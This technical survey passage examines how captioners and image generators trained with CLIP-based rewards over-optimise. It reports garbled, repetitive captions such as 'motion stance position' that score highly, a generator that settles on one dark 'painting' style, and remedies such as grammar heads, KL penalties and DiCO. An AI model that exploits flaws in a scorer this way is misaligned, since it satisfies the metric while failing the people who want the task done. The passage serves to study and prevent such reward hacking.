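The most direct evidence comes from *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* by Cho and colleagues. Captioners trained to match human captions tend to mention only the most prominent objects, because human captions do the same. Earlier researchers tried to get more specific captions by rewarding those that let a retrieval model find the right image. According to Cho and colleagues, that reward had to be carefully balanced with a second one for resembling human captions. They wanted a reward that used no human captions.

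Their captioner first had 15 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training on MS COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. It then had 25 epochs of reinforcement learning with this update:

$$\left(R(\hat{c}_{\text{beam}}) - R(\hat{c}_{\text{greedy}})\right) \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat{c}_{\text{beam}} \mid I)$$

Here $I$ is the image and $R$ is the reward. The greedy caption $\hat{c}_{\text{greedy}}$ takes the most likely next word at every step, while $\hat{c}_{\text{beam}}$ comes from beam search, which keeps several partial captions at each step and returns the best one. The method is policy gradient, as in the translation game. It is called self-critical sequence training because the baseline is the score of the model's own greedy caption. The objective has no KL penalty or other term to keep the model close to the captioner from the first 15 epochs.

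Cho and colleagues compared several rewards. In the table, R@1 is the percentage of captions for which a CLIP-based search ranks the right image first. CIDEr, like BLEU, compares a caption's word sequences with those in human captions, but it gives rare sequences more weight and can exceed 100.

| Reward | CLIP-S | R@1 | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.758 | 21.8 | 110.3 | 32.5 |
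| CIDEr | 0.759 | 20.9 | 124.9 | 38.2 |
| CLIP-S | 0.860 | 42.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 0.772 | 24.4 | 124.6 | 37.7 |
| CLIP-S and a grammar score | 0.793 | 35.8 | 71.0 | 16.9 |

With CLIP-S as the only reward, the rate at which a search engine found the right image from its caption nearly doubled, exceeding the 29.5% rate for human captions. The search engine was a CLIP model, so this is not an independent check. Both measures of similarity to human captions fell sharply.

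All seven of the CLIP-S captions that Cho and colleagues print end with some mixture of "motion", "stance" and "position", whatever the picture shows. The caption for a photograph of aircraft seen through an airport window ends "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". A zebra's caption ends "stance position stance", and a train's ends "motion stance ear stance". The openings are more sensible. The aircraft caption begins with several rows of planes parked outside a terminal, which is accurate and more specific than the ordinary model's captions usually are.

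### How much of the fall in CIDEr is damage

A caption can get a low CIDEr score because it is garbled or because it contains correct details that the five human captions leave out. Cho and colleagues give the example of a street scene in which their grammar-rewarded model mentioned a blue sign that none of the human captions did.

In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) report that ShareGPT4V, a large multimodal model that writes long descriptions, scored 0.0 on CIDEr. When they graded human captions against other people's captions of the same images, the human captions scored only 87.6, well below many captioning models. A fall in CIDEr from 110 to 80 may therefore be harmless, and even a score near zero cannot be explained without a second measure.

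Cho and colleagues built such a measure, FineCapEval, by asking five people to write a detailed caption for each of 1,000 images. Against these captions, the CLIP-S model scored 13.9 on CIDEr, no worse than the ordinary model's 13.5. It also used more of the words people had chosen for the background (20.8% against 11.6%) and the objects (26.4% against 13.0%). This word count doesn't penalise length or repetition, so a long list of nouns scores well. The model trained on CLIP-S plus a grammar score reached a CIDEr of 19.3, which suggests that garbled wording was lowering the CLIP-S model's score despite its extra detail.

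Some of the extra detail was also wrong. One CLIP-S caption describes two adult elephants and a baby, while all five human captions describe a single elephant. Another mentions macaroni and pasta on a dog's plate, but two of the human captions describe the food as broccoli.

*Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, 2024) asked people to judge captions from Cho and colleagues' CLIP-S model, which Cho and colleagues had not done. People compared pairs of captions, one from the paper's own system and one from a competitor. They chose the CLIP-S caption as more helpful to someone who can't see the image only 11.2% of the time, and as more correct, in both grammar and accuracy, 17.9% of the time. The model with the added grammar score did much better against the same opponent, at 41.3% and 36.7%, so for human readers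 the garbling outweighed the gain in detail.

### Why CLIP lets the grammar go

CLIP learned from batches of $N$ images and their captions. For each image $i$, training reduces

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. The loss falls when an image's own caption scores above the other captions in the batch.

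Those other captions in the sum describe other images. None is a scrambled copy of the right caption, so training does not push CLIP to score "grass the on lies dog a" lower than "a dog lies on the grass". An encoder that registers the words and mostly ignores their order can already tell this caption from one about a bus at night. Cho and colleagues attribute the problem to CLIP's lack of a language-modelling objective, meaning that it was not trained to predict the next word. The Winoground result described earlier, where CLIP did worse than random guessing on captions that differ only in word order, fits this account.

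This explains why ungrammatical captions can score well, but not why training produces them. It probably does so because CLIP-S does not penalise extra words. Each added word may move the text vector slightly closer to the image vector, and the model gets no reward for ending the sentence. "Motion" and "stance" may bring a text vector closer to photographs in general, so adding them could raise the score of any caption. Cho and colleagues did not test this.

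Sarto and colleagues offer another explanation, that CLIP learned from noisy web text, much of which is badly written. As a remedy, they tested PAC-S++, a scorer made by training CLIP further on the clean captions of MS COCO, with machine-generated captions and images as additional correct examples. If bad web text were the whole problem, captioning models trained on this scorer should not repeat words or lose grammar.

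### Counting the repetitions

Sarto and colleagues trained the same captioner on different rewards with the self-critical method, for one epoch. They counted the repeated words and word pairs in each caption, and measured the share of captions that end on a preposition, conjunction or determiner, as in "Three people sitting on a bench on a". The captioner took its visual features from one of two CLIP image encoders, and all columns except the last show results for the smaller encoder.

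| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption | Repeated pairs per caption | Unfinished captions | Unfinished captions, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 112.4 | 1.47 | 0.09 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| CIDEr | 129.6 | 1.32 | 0.04 | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| CLIP-S | 1.1 | 12.23 | 4.74 | 99.2% | 34.8% |
| PAC-S++ | 36.3 | 5.13 | 1.43 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| CLIP-S plus similarity to human captions | 92.5 | 2.57 | 0.63 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
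| PAC-S++ plus similarity to human captions | 109.1 | 1.79 | 0.25 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

An ordinary caption repeats one or two words, usually "a" or "of". Training on CLIP-S raised the number to about twelve. Repeated word pairs increased even more steeply, from roughly one per eleven captions to nearly five per caption, so the model was repeating whole phrases.

Sarto and colleagues report unfinished captions as "%Incorrect", but they check only the last word, so a caption that repeats "rusty" six times and ends on "background" counts as correct. The rate for CLIP-S was 99.2% with one image encoder and 34.8% with the other, although the captions were about equally repetitive. Training on CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones, also left a quarter to a third of them unfinished. Perhaps a stray "on a" raises the CIDEr score because it matches a sequence common in human captions. If so,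 over-optimisation also affects rewards based on human text, though it does much less harm there.

Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues used a broader test, a classifier that labels whole captions as grammatical or not. It labelled only 2.6% to 24.7% of captions as grammatical when the models had undergone self-critical training on CLIP-S, depending on the image encoder. CLIP-S rose and CIDEr fell from the very start of training, so stopping early offers little protection. With PAC-S, an earlier version of PAC-S++, the best checkpoint by a measure that includes human captions was the one after the first epoch.

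In the PAC-S++ row, cleaner data more than halved the repetition, so noisy web text probably contributes to CLIP's weakness. But captions still repeated over three times as many words as after ordinary training, possibly because PAC-S++ keeps CLIP's contrastive objective and has no scrambled captions among its wrong answers.

Comparing captions with human ones using CLIP's own text encoder also reduced the damage, as the last two rows show, so the encoder is probably sensitive to garbling. Stray words probably change a caption's vector in a way that lowers its similarity to the human captions but leaves its similarity to the image unchanged or even raises it.

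### Teaching the scorer to recognise bad captions

The simplest remedy is to put grammar into the reward. Cho and colleagues made bad captions from good ones by repeating, removing, inserting, replacing or shuffling words. They then added a small network, the grammar head, that takes CLIP's text vector and outputs the probability $g(c)$ that caption $c$ is grammatical. They trained the head and the text encoder together, keeping CLIP's original objective alongside the new one so that the encoder would still match captions to images. The new reward was

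$$R(I, c) = 2 \times \text{CLIP-S}(I, c) + g(c)$$

If the head classifies captions with full confidence, an ungrammatical caption needs a CLIP-S 0.5 higher than a grammatical one to get the same reward. Training on CLIP-S alone had raised the score by only 0.10. The grammar term should therefore easily outweigh any gain in CLIP-S from a fault that the head detects, but it has no effect on faults that the head misses.

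The garbled endings disappeared from the printed examples. CIDEr recovered from 11.2 to 71.0, while R@1 fell from 42.5 to 35.8, still far above the 21.8 of ordinary training. Cho and colleagues also had ten people compare captions for each of 50 images. Overall, people preferred the new captions to the CIDEr-trained model's by 51.0% to 30.8%, and to the ordinary model's by 49.0% to 41.8%. The margin over the ordinary model is modest, though Cho and colleagues call the preference strong, and the two were nearly tied on relations between objects (44.6% to 44.2%).

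A captioner can also supply the bad examples itself. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, describe a system called Self-Cap that works in three steps:

1. They train one captioner on a CLIP-S reward and another on a PAC-S reward, in both cases with similarity to human captions included, and collect the captions that each writes.
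2. They fine-tune CLIP with these captions as additional wrong answers, so that every image in a batch of $N$ has to pick its own caption out of $3N$.
3. They train a fresh captioner with the fine-tuned CLIP as the reward.

The second step adds to the sum bad descriptions of the right image, which were missing from CLIP's original training. Repeated words fell to 2.6 per caption, compared with 11.2 under plain CLIP-S, and CIDEr reached 81.4.

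The source of the bad examples strongly affected the results. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues obtained a CIDEr score of 81.4 using only the captioners' own output, 60.4 when they added hand-made corruptions such as repeated, missing or swapped words, and 41.2 using only the hand-made corruptions. Random corruptions apparently differ from the faults that training produces.

Hand-made corruptions had worked better for Cho and colleagues. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues themselves counted 1.5 repeated words per caption from the grammar-head model, about the normal rate, and 2.7 from Self-Cap with similar visual features. The difference may be that the grammar-head model uses the corrupted examples to train a separate grammar score, which can penalise a garbled caption without changing the score for how well its content matches the image, while Self-Cap uses one similarity score for both.

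### A frozen language model with three safeguards

Training could change the weights that produce the English in all of these captioners. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with ESPER, a system that keeps both CLIP and the language model GPT-2 frozen. ESPER trains only a small network that turns CLIP's image vector into ten vectors, which GPT-2 receives in place of the opening words of a prompt. The main reward is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and for the text that GPT-2 then writes.

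Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee good English, because an unusual set of input vectors can still draw strange text out of a normal language model. Yu and colleagues expected the system to find incoherent text with high rewards, so they added three safeguards:

- A KL penalty holds the policy near GPT-2 without the image.
- A likelihood term penalises any token whose negative log-probability under a text-only model exceeds $70/l$, where $l$ is the length of the text in tokens.
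- A repetition penalty counts repeated words, pairs and triples.

The limit in the likelihood term gets stricter as the text gets longer. In a 20-token caption, a token can have a negative log-probability of up to 3.5 before the penalty starts, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%. In a 40-token caption, the limit is 1.75, or a probability of about 17%. The stricter limit would discourage a long tail of unlikely words.

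The separate repetition penalty is there because language models often assign high probability to repetitive text. A KL penalty or a likelihood term could fail to prevent such text, as with the carbon chains in Jaques and colleagues' molecules.

ESPER's captions were mostly fluent. One version used a GPT-2 that had first learned the style of MS COCO captions from text alone, and it scored 78.2 on CIDEr without seeing any image paired with its caption. The version without that step scored 29.1, so much of the higher score reflects style. Human raters found ESPER's text more relevant and informative than text from a system that uses CLIP to steer GPT-2 word by word, but slightly less fluent for stories and instructions.

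ESPER's KL penalty resembles the one that failed in Lu and colleagues' translation game, because the reference model cannot see the input that the policy has to describe. ESPER evidently still learned to describe images. But Yu and colleagues did not test the safeguards one at a time, so its fluency could come from any of them or from the frozen weights.

### Restraint without a new reward

Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues kept the reward and changed the training. Their method, Direct CLIP-based Optimization or DiCO, starts from the objective with a KL penalty and its best policy, the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Solved for the reward, that formula becomes

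$$r(c) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} + \beta \ln Z$$

A policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every caption, and training can adjust them until the implied rewards agree with CLIP's ranking. At each step the captioner writes five captions for an image. The one with the highest CLIP-S is the winner $c_w$, and the other four are losers $c_i$. The loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_w)} - \beta \sum_{i=1}^{4} \gamma_i \ln \frac{\pi(c_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_i)}\right)$$

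where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for captions that scored further below the winner. The unknown $Z$ cancels out.

The restraint comes from the shape of $\sigma$. At the start, the policy equals the reference model and the bracket is zero. As the winner gains on the losers, the bracket grows and the pressure to widen the gap weakens. A relative gain of 10 nats reduces that pressure to about a quarter of its initial strength when β is 0.2, and to about three quarters when β is 0.05. Self-critical training lacks this restraint because it responds to any difference in reward, however far the policy has already moved.

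The next table compares the methods on the same type of captioner, with visual features from the smaller CLIP encoder. The figures come from the two papers by Moratelli's group.

| Training | CLIP-S | R@1 | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.755 | 24.8 | 112.4 | 1.5 |
| Self-critical, CLIP-S reward | 0.851 | 43.4 | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| Self-critical, PAC-S reward | 0.810 | 50.0 | 40.7 | 5.1 |
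| Self-critical, Self-Cap reward | 0.800 | 47.1 | 81.4 | 2.6 |
| DiCO, CLIP-S reward | 0.825 | 46.3 | 81.7 | 1.9 |
| DiCO, PAC-S reward | 0.814 | 52.9 | 84.8 | 1.9 |

When both methods trained on CLIP-S, DiCO cut repetition to 1.9 words per caption, from 11.2 with self-critical training. The grammar classifier accepted 94.8% of DiCO's captions, compared with 3.9% for self-critical training. DiCO's CLIP-S score was lower, at 0.825 compared with 0.851, but still well above the 0.755 from ordinary training. Its CIDEr score of about 82 is close to the 87.6 that human captions get when scored against one another.

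The retrieval column suggests that the last part of the rise in CLIP-S did not help captions identify their images, even when CLIP does the matching. Self-critical training on CLIP-S produced the highest CLIP-S in the table, but its captions identified the right image less often than those of any other reinforced or DiCO-trained model. Words that raise a caption's similarity to its own image and to most other images by the same amount would increase CLIP-S without improving retrieval. As in the translation game, models could do the task well without using strange English.

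A second comparison holds the reward roughly constant. With the larger image encoder, a version of DiCO with one losing caption per image reached a PAC-S of 0.861, and self-critical training reached 0.862. DiCO had a higher CIDEr (109.5 against 51.1) but a lower R@1 (41.4 against 46.7), so it gave up some specificity.

As the theory predicts, higher values of β within the tested range of 0.05 to 0.3 kept the captions closer to those of the original model, with CIDEr above 100, but lowered CLIP-S and PAC-S. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues chose 0.2 as a compromise. This value does not carry over to reinforcement learning on raw CLIP scores, because DiCO uses CLIP only to rank captions and weight the losing ones, so the scale of CLIP-S has little effect on which β works best.

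### Comparing the remedies

A grammar head and a retrained scorer both require someone to anticipate the faults or collect examples of them. Self-Cap's poor results with hand-made corruptions show how easily those examples can fail to match the real faults. Further training could also introduce faults that neither captioner produced in the first step. Keeping the captioner close to a reference model requires no list of faults, but it also limits harmless changes, such as longer and more detailed captions. The two approaches work together, since DiCO had better retrieval and slightly higher CIDEr with PAC-S than with CLIP-S.

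The evidence for a likelihood term is weaker, because ESPER always combined it with a KL penalty and a repetition penalty. In Lee and colleagues' translation experiments, which are a better guide to its effect alone, it restored most of the grammar but narrowed the vocabulary.

DiCO is the strongest evidence in captioning that staying near a reference model preserves language under a CLIP reward, but it is not a clean test of the KL penalty. Unlike self-critical training, DiCO both learns from rankings and keeps the captioner near a reference model, and either change could have helped. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues also trained a captioner on CLIP-S with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that ESPER uses. Its CIDEr ended at 2.3, but its CLIP-S also fell, from 0.758 to 0.732. Because training lowered the reward it was meant to raise, this run can't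 show whether a penalty would prevent over-optimisation. The missing experiment is a repeat of Cho and colleagues' training run with a KL term added to the objective and everything else unchanged.

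## 2025: CLIP-scored reinforcement learning reaches image tokens

Yuan and colleagues trained the same image generator with and without a KL term, a comparison still missing from captioning research. However, their reward mixed CLIP with other scores. Their study was one of several in 2025 that applied GRPO to image tokens. DeepSeek researchers had introduced the algorithm a year earlier to improve mathematical reasoning in language models.

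### One GRPO update

A single update has five steps:

1. The policy generates a group of $G$ images for one prompt. Yuan and colleagues used groups of 8.
2. The reward model gives each decoded image $i$ a score $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score $\bar r$ from each $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$. The result is the image's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$.
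4. Every token in the image receives that advantage, and the update raises or lowers its probability accordingly, up to a limit.
5. A KL term with weight β pulls the token probabilities back towards the reference model.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to maximising

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, d_{i,t}\Big]$$

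where $T$ is the number of tokens in an image and $d_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence at one position. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, trains a second network to predict rewards and uses the predictions as a baseline. The group mean makes that network unnecessary.

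The clip function sets the limit in step 4. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops increasing the objective once the token is 20% more likely than when the model sampled it. But this limit resets with each new group of samples, so over ten rounds a token could still become about six times as likely (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). In strictly on-policy training, where each batch of samples is used for a single update, $w$ equals 1 and the clip has no effect. Yuan and colleagues describe their training as on-policy, so the KL term was probably its only explicit restraint. Either way, the KL term is the only part of the formula that refers to the frozen model.

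### How normalising changes the meaning of β

Suppose four images for one prompt get CLIP cosines of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.35. The mean is 0.32, and the standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.02^2 + 0.01^2 + 0^2 + 0.03^2}{4}} \approx 0.0187$$

Dividing the deviations by 0.0187 gives advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. This standard deviation follows *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026), which divides by the group size inside the square root. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which makes the advantages about 13% smaller.

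Scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60 would produce the same advantages, although the gaps are ten times as wide. A lead of 0.03 can therefore affect training as much as a lead of 0.30. If the four pictures are equally good but CLIP scores one higher for its background texture, the update is as large as if only that picture showed what the prompt asked for.

Normalising also weakens the penalty. Multiplying an image's advantage and its penalty by $s$ turns them back into raw reward units:

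$$s\,(A_i - \beta D_i) = (r_i - \bar r) - \beta s\, D_i$$

Here $D_i$ is the estimated divergence summed over the image's tokens. Averaging over $T$ tokens instead would divide both parts equally, so it wouldn't change their balance. In raw units, the penalty's weight is β·s instead of β, which is 0.0019 for β = 0.1 and the four cosines above. At that weight, the garbled output in the earlier three-output example would need a reward only 0.017 higher than the ordinary one's to outscore it.

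The β in a GRPO paper therefore can't be compared with the β in the textbook formula, or with the β in another GRPO paper that uses a different reward. Multiplying the reward by a constant no longer changes the update, because $s$ grows by the same factor, so raw cosines and CLIP-S are equivalent. But $s$ differs between prompts and changes during training. As the images for a prompt come to have similar scores, $s$ shrinks, and so does the effective penalty.

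Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to keep the policy's divergence near a target. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, language-model training has since moved to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning drop the KL term entirely. Under GRPO, how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy can vary even when β is fixed.

### The KL term pulls in an unexpected direction

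The exact divergence at one position is a sum over all 16,384 codebook entries. GRPO estimates it from the sampled token alone. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, the ratio of that token's probabilities under the reference model and the policy, the estimate is

$$d = \rho - \ln \rho - 1$$

If the policy gives the sampled token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.1, then ρ is 0.2 and $d$ is 0.81. If the two probabilities are swapped, ρ is 5 and $d$ is 2.39. The estimate is never negative, and it is zero only when both models give the token the same probability.

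The average of $d$ over the policy's own samples equals the KL divergence. The average of $\rho$ is 1, because $\sum_x \pi(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)/\pi(x)$ is the sum of the reference probabilities. The $\rho$ and $-1$ terms therefore cancel on average, leaving only the average of $-\ln\rho$. In the earlier two-entry codebook example, where the policy probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference is an even split, the two estimates are 0.143 and 2.391. Their average, weighted by the policy probabilities, is 0.37, the correct divergence.

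A correct value doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. GRPO puts $d$ into the training loss and differentiates it, treating the sampled token as given. Since $\nabla\rho = -\rho\,\nabla\ln\pi$, one token contributes

$$\nabla d = (1-\rho)\,\nabla \ln \pi(x)$$

The average over the policy's samples is

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi(x)}\right)\nabla \ln \pi(x) = \sum_x \nabla\pi(x) - \sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\nabla \ln \pi(x)$$

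The first sum on the right is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The second, with its minus sign, is the gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence with its two arguments swapped, usually called the forward KL. In the two-entry example, the logged divergence would be 0.37, but training would follow the gradient of the forward KL, which is 0.51.

The mismatch arises because changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples, and differentiating $d$ leaves this out. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, pointed out the error in GRPO's published pseudocode and in open-source libraries, including TRL. (They use "reverse" for the direction that most others call forward.) They call the restraining effect incidental. It comes entirely from the ρ − 1 term, which is there to reduce noise, and without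 it, the average gradient would be zero. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues for choosing the KL term by its gradient, whereas GRPO chose it as an estimate of the KL value.

The swap changes which policy is best. For the forward KL, Tang and Munos give the optimum as

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\lambda - r(x)}$$

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three outputs in the earlier example, the two penalties give these shares:

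| β | Garbled, textbook KL | Garbled, forward KL | Ordinary, textbook KL | Ordinary, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 30.0% | 84.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.02 | 7.9% | 86.0% | 39.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.01 | 95.4% | 93.0% | 0.3% | 6.0% |

At β = 0.1, λ lies just above the garbled output's reward of 0.45. The ordinary output gets 0.1 × 0.9/0.15, or 60%, the better one gets 10%, and the garbled one gets the remaining 30%. The forward KL mainly penalises a policy for dropping outputs the reference model produces, which helps preserve variety. It hardly penalises the policy for adding outputs the reference model would almost never produce, so it does little to prevent artefacts.

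The table assumes a single choice among whole outputs and training that reaches its optimum, though real runs may never come close to it. For sequences, Tang and Munos show that the per-token gradients don't add up to the gradient of any standard divergence between whole sequences, because the policy generates the earlier tokens, whereas the forward KL would require the reference model to generate them.

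The same weakness appears at the level of a single token. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5. The factor 1 − ρ is 0.8 if the reference probability is 0.1, and 0.9998 if it is 0.0001, so the penalty is barely stronger for a token that is extremely unlikely under the reference than for one that is mildly overused. In the correct gradient, the factors are 1.6 and 8.5. If the policy instead gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, the factor is −499, compared with −6.2 in the correct gradient. Such tokens are rarely sampled, but each one produces a very large gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports sudden gradient spikes when training a diffusion language model with this estimator.

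In ordinary language models, the error seems to reduce performance somewhat without making training unstable. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems. They compared GRPO's version with the older method used by Ziegler and colleagues, which subtracts the log-ratio from the reward and gives the correct gradient. Training was stable with both methods, but the older one scored higher. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, its average advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training material. GRPO's version kept a higher entropy and a lower forward KL, as expected from the derivation. These experiments don't show which version protects better against a flawed scorer, because their reward was a check against the known answer, which leaves much less to exploit than a CLIP score does.

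This can be fixed by using the gradient of half the squared log-ratio, which is a biased estimate of the divergence but has the correct gradient on the policy's own samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a version that reports the value of $d$ but follows this gradient. Image researchers have mostly kept the original estimate. Yuan and colleagues give the formula for $d$ and ran GRPO with TRL, as did Wang and colleagues. *StyleVAR* (2026), which transfers artistic styles between images, uses the same per-token estimate.

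### SimpleAR: a plain CLIP reward that worked

SimpleAR, published in April 2025, provides the strongest evidence that CLIP alone can be a useful reward for image tokens. Wang and colleagues applied GRPO to models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They compared plain CLIP with HPSv2, an existing version of the same CLIP model fine-tuned on human preferences between images.

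They measured the effect with GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether each picture shows the right objects in the right number, colours and positions.

| Parameters | Reward | Two objects | Position | Colour attribution | GenEval overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | None | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 billion | HPSv2 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 billion | CLIP | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
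| 1.5 billion | None | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 billion | HPSv2 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 billion | CLIP | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Training with the CLIP reward raised the smaller model's overall score by 0.06 (the paper misprints this as 0.6) and the larger model's by 0.02. Wang and colleagues also plotted the reward and GenEval score during training, and the two rose together, without the point that defines over-optimisation, where GenEval starts to fall as the reward keeps rising.

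The gains only partly match CLIP's known weakness with relations between words. Position, which depends on telling "left of" from "right of", improved least. Colour attribution improved most, even though it requires matching two colours to the correct objects, which a scorer that ignored word order entirely could not reward. Perhaps CLIP distinguishes these short, simple prompts better than Winoground's deliberately confusing captions.

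Length may be one reason a CLIP reward helped here but ruined the captions. The captioners could keep adding words that raised the score, whereas a SimpleAR image always has 4,096 tokens. The frozen decoder may also help, because it turns any tokens into an image made of plausible patches. The KL term in SimpleAR's objective may matter too, since the captioners whose language collapsed were trained without one.

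The results show that training with a CLIP reward can make an image generator follow prompts better. They cannot show how much the KL term contributed, because Wang and colleagues state no value for β and made no comparison run without the KL term. GenEval is also limited as a second measure, because it checks whether the requested things are present, which is close to what CLIP scores. It would not detect whether every picture for a prompt had the same composition or an odd texture.

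### A CLIP reward that ignores the request

Gallici and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Next-Scale Visual Autoregressive Models with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used CLIP in a way that risks reward over-optimisation. Their generator, VAR, produces a very coarse grid of tokens for the whole picture and then a series of finer grids, predicting all the tokens of each grid at once rather than in raster order. Its input is one of the 1,000 category labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rather than a text prompt.

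The CLIP reward compared every image with the same text, "a painting", whatever the label. The model had seen few paintings, because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect photographs and avoid paintings. It still raised its score in a simple way, by producing dark scenes with dramatic lighting that Gallici and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde liken to Caravaggio's. Adding a second reward for attractiveness suppressed this look and brought back colour and a wider range of styles. The researchers interpret the result as a sign that the model had learned to paint by exploration. The dark look also looks like an early stage of over-optimisation, in which one stock style scores well for every subject.

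This reward doesn't depend on whether the image matches its label. A single good "painting" would receive the maximum reward for a goldfish, a volcano and a teapot, much as any private code did in the translation game. Only the KL term keeps the image related to the label. When Gallici and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde varied β, a model with too little regularisation soon learned to exploit the reward and stopped producing images that matched the labels. They also credit the penalty with preventing nearly identical images for different labels. They used a β of 0.2 in their main experiments and call the per-token penalty essential for preserving the original model's quality.

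Even at that setting, the connection weakened somewhat. In a separate experiment, Gallici and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde rewarded only attractiveness, as predicted by a small network on top of CLIP trained on people's ratings from 1 to 10. The larger model, with 2 billion parameters, rose from 4.80 to 5.80, compared with 4.91 for real ImageNet photographs. The share of its images for which a standard classifier listed the correct label among its top five guesses fell from 99.8% to 90%. The failure rate therefore rose from one image in 500 to one in ten, although the researchers conclude that the model had not moved far from ImageNet. The smaller model, with 310 million parameters, improved its attractiveness score almost as much, from 4.64 to 5.55, while its top-five accuracy fell much less, from 97.8% to 95.9%.

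*NextFlow* (2026) reports that when a model generates by scales, the learning signal from the later, finer grids dominates and destabilises training, even though the early grids decide the picture's overall structure. It therefore trains only the coarse grids and freezes the policy for the fine ones. This should also limit how far a reward can alter fine texture.

### AR-GRPO: better-looking images, less variety

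Yuan and colleagues published AR-GRPO in August 2025. They started from the LlamaGen models and trained one set on ImageNet labels and another on text prompts. Their reward was a sum of several scores:

- CLIP and HPSv2 measured whether the image fits the label or prompt.
- MANIQA, a network that rates image quality without a reference picture, measured sharpness and detail.
- A small vision-language model judged realism, for example by answering whether the picture has any strange features.

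AR-GRPO adds coarse copies of the CLIP and HPSv2 scores to its reward, each rounded to 0.5, 1 or 1.5, because the policy was expected to exploit both scorers. A slight rise in the underlying score usually leaves the rounded one unchanged. But the continuous scores remain in the sum, so slight rises still increase the total reward. During training, the CLIP part of the reward stayed fairly flat while HPSv2, MANIQA and one of the realism scores climbed, so AR-GRPO is weaker evidence about the effects of optimising against CLIP than its list of rewards suggests.

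Four measures describe the label-conditioned models' results. The Inception Score is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. FID is the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall the share of real images that the generator's output covers. The table gives results for the smallest model at 256 × 256 pixels, including the run without a KL term.

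| LlamaGen-B | Inception Score | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 193.61 | 5.46 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| GRPO with KL term (β = 0.1) | 211.67 | 5.91 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| GRPO without KL term | 220.57 | 7.83 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

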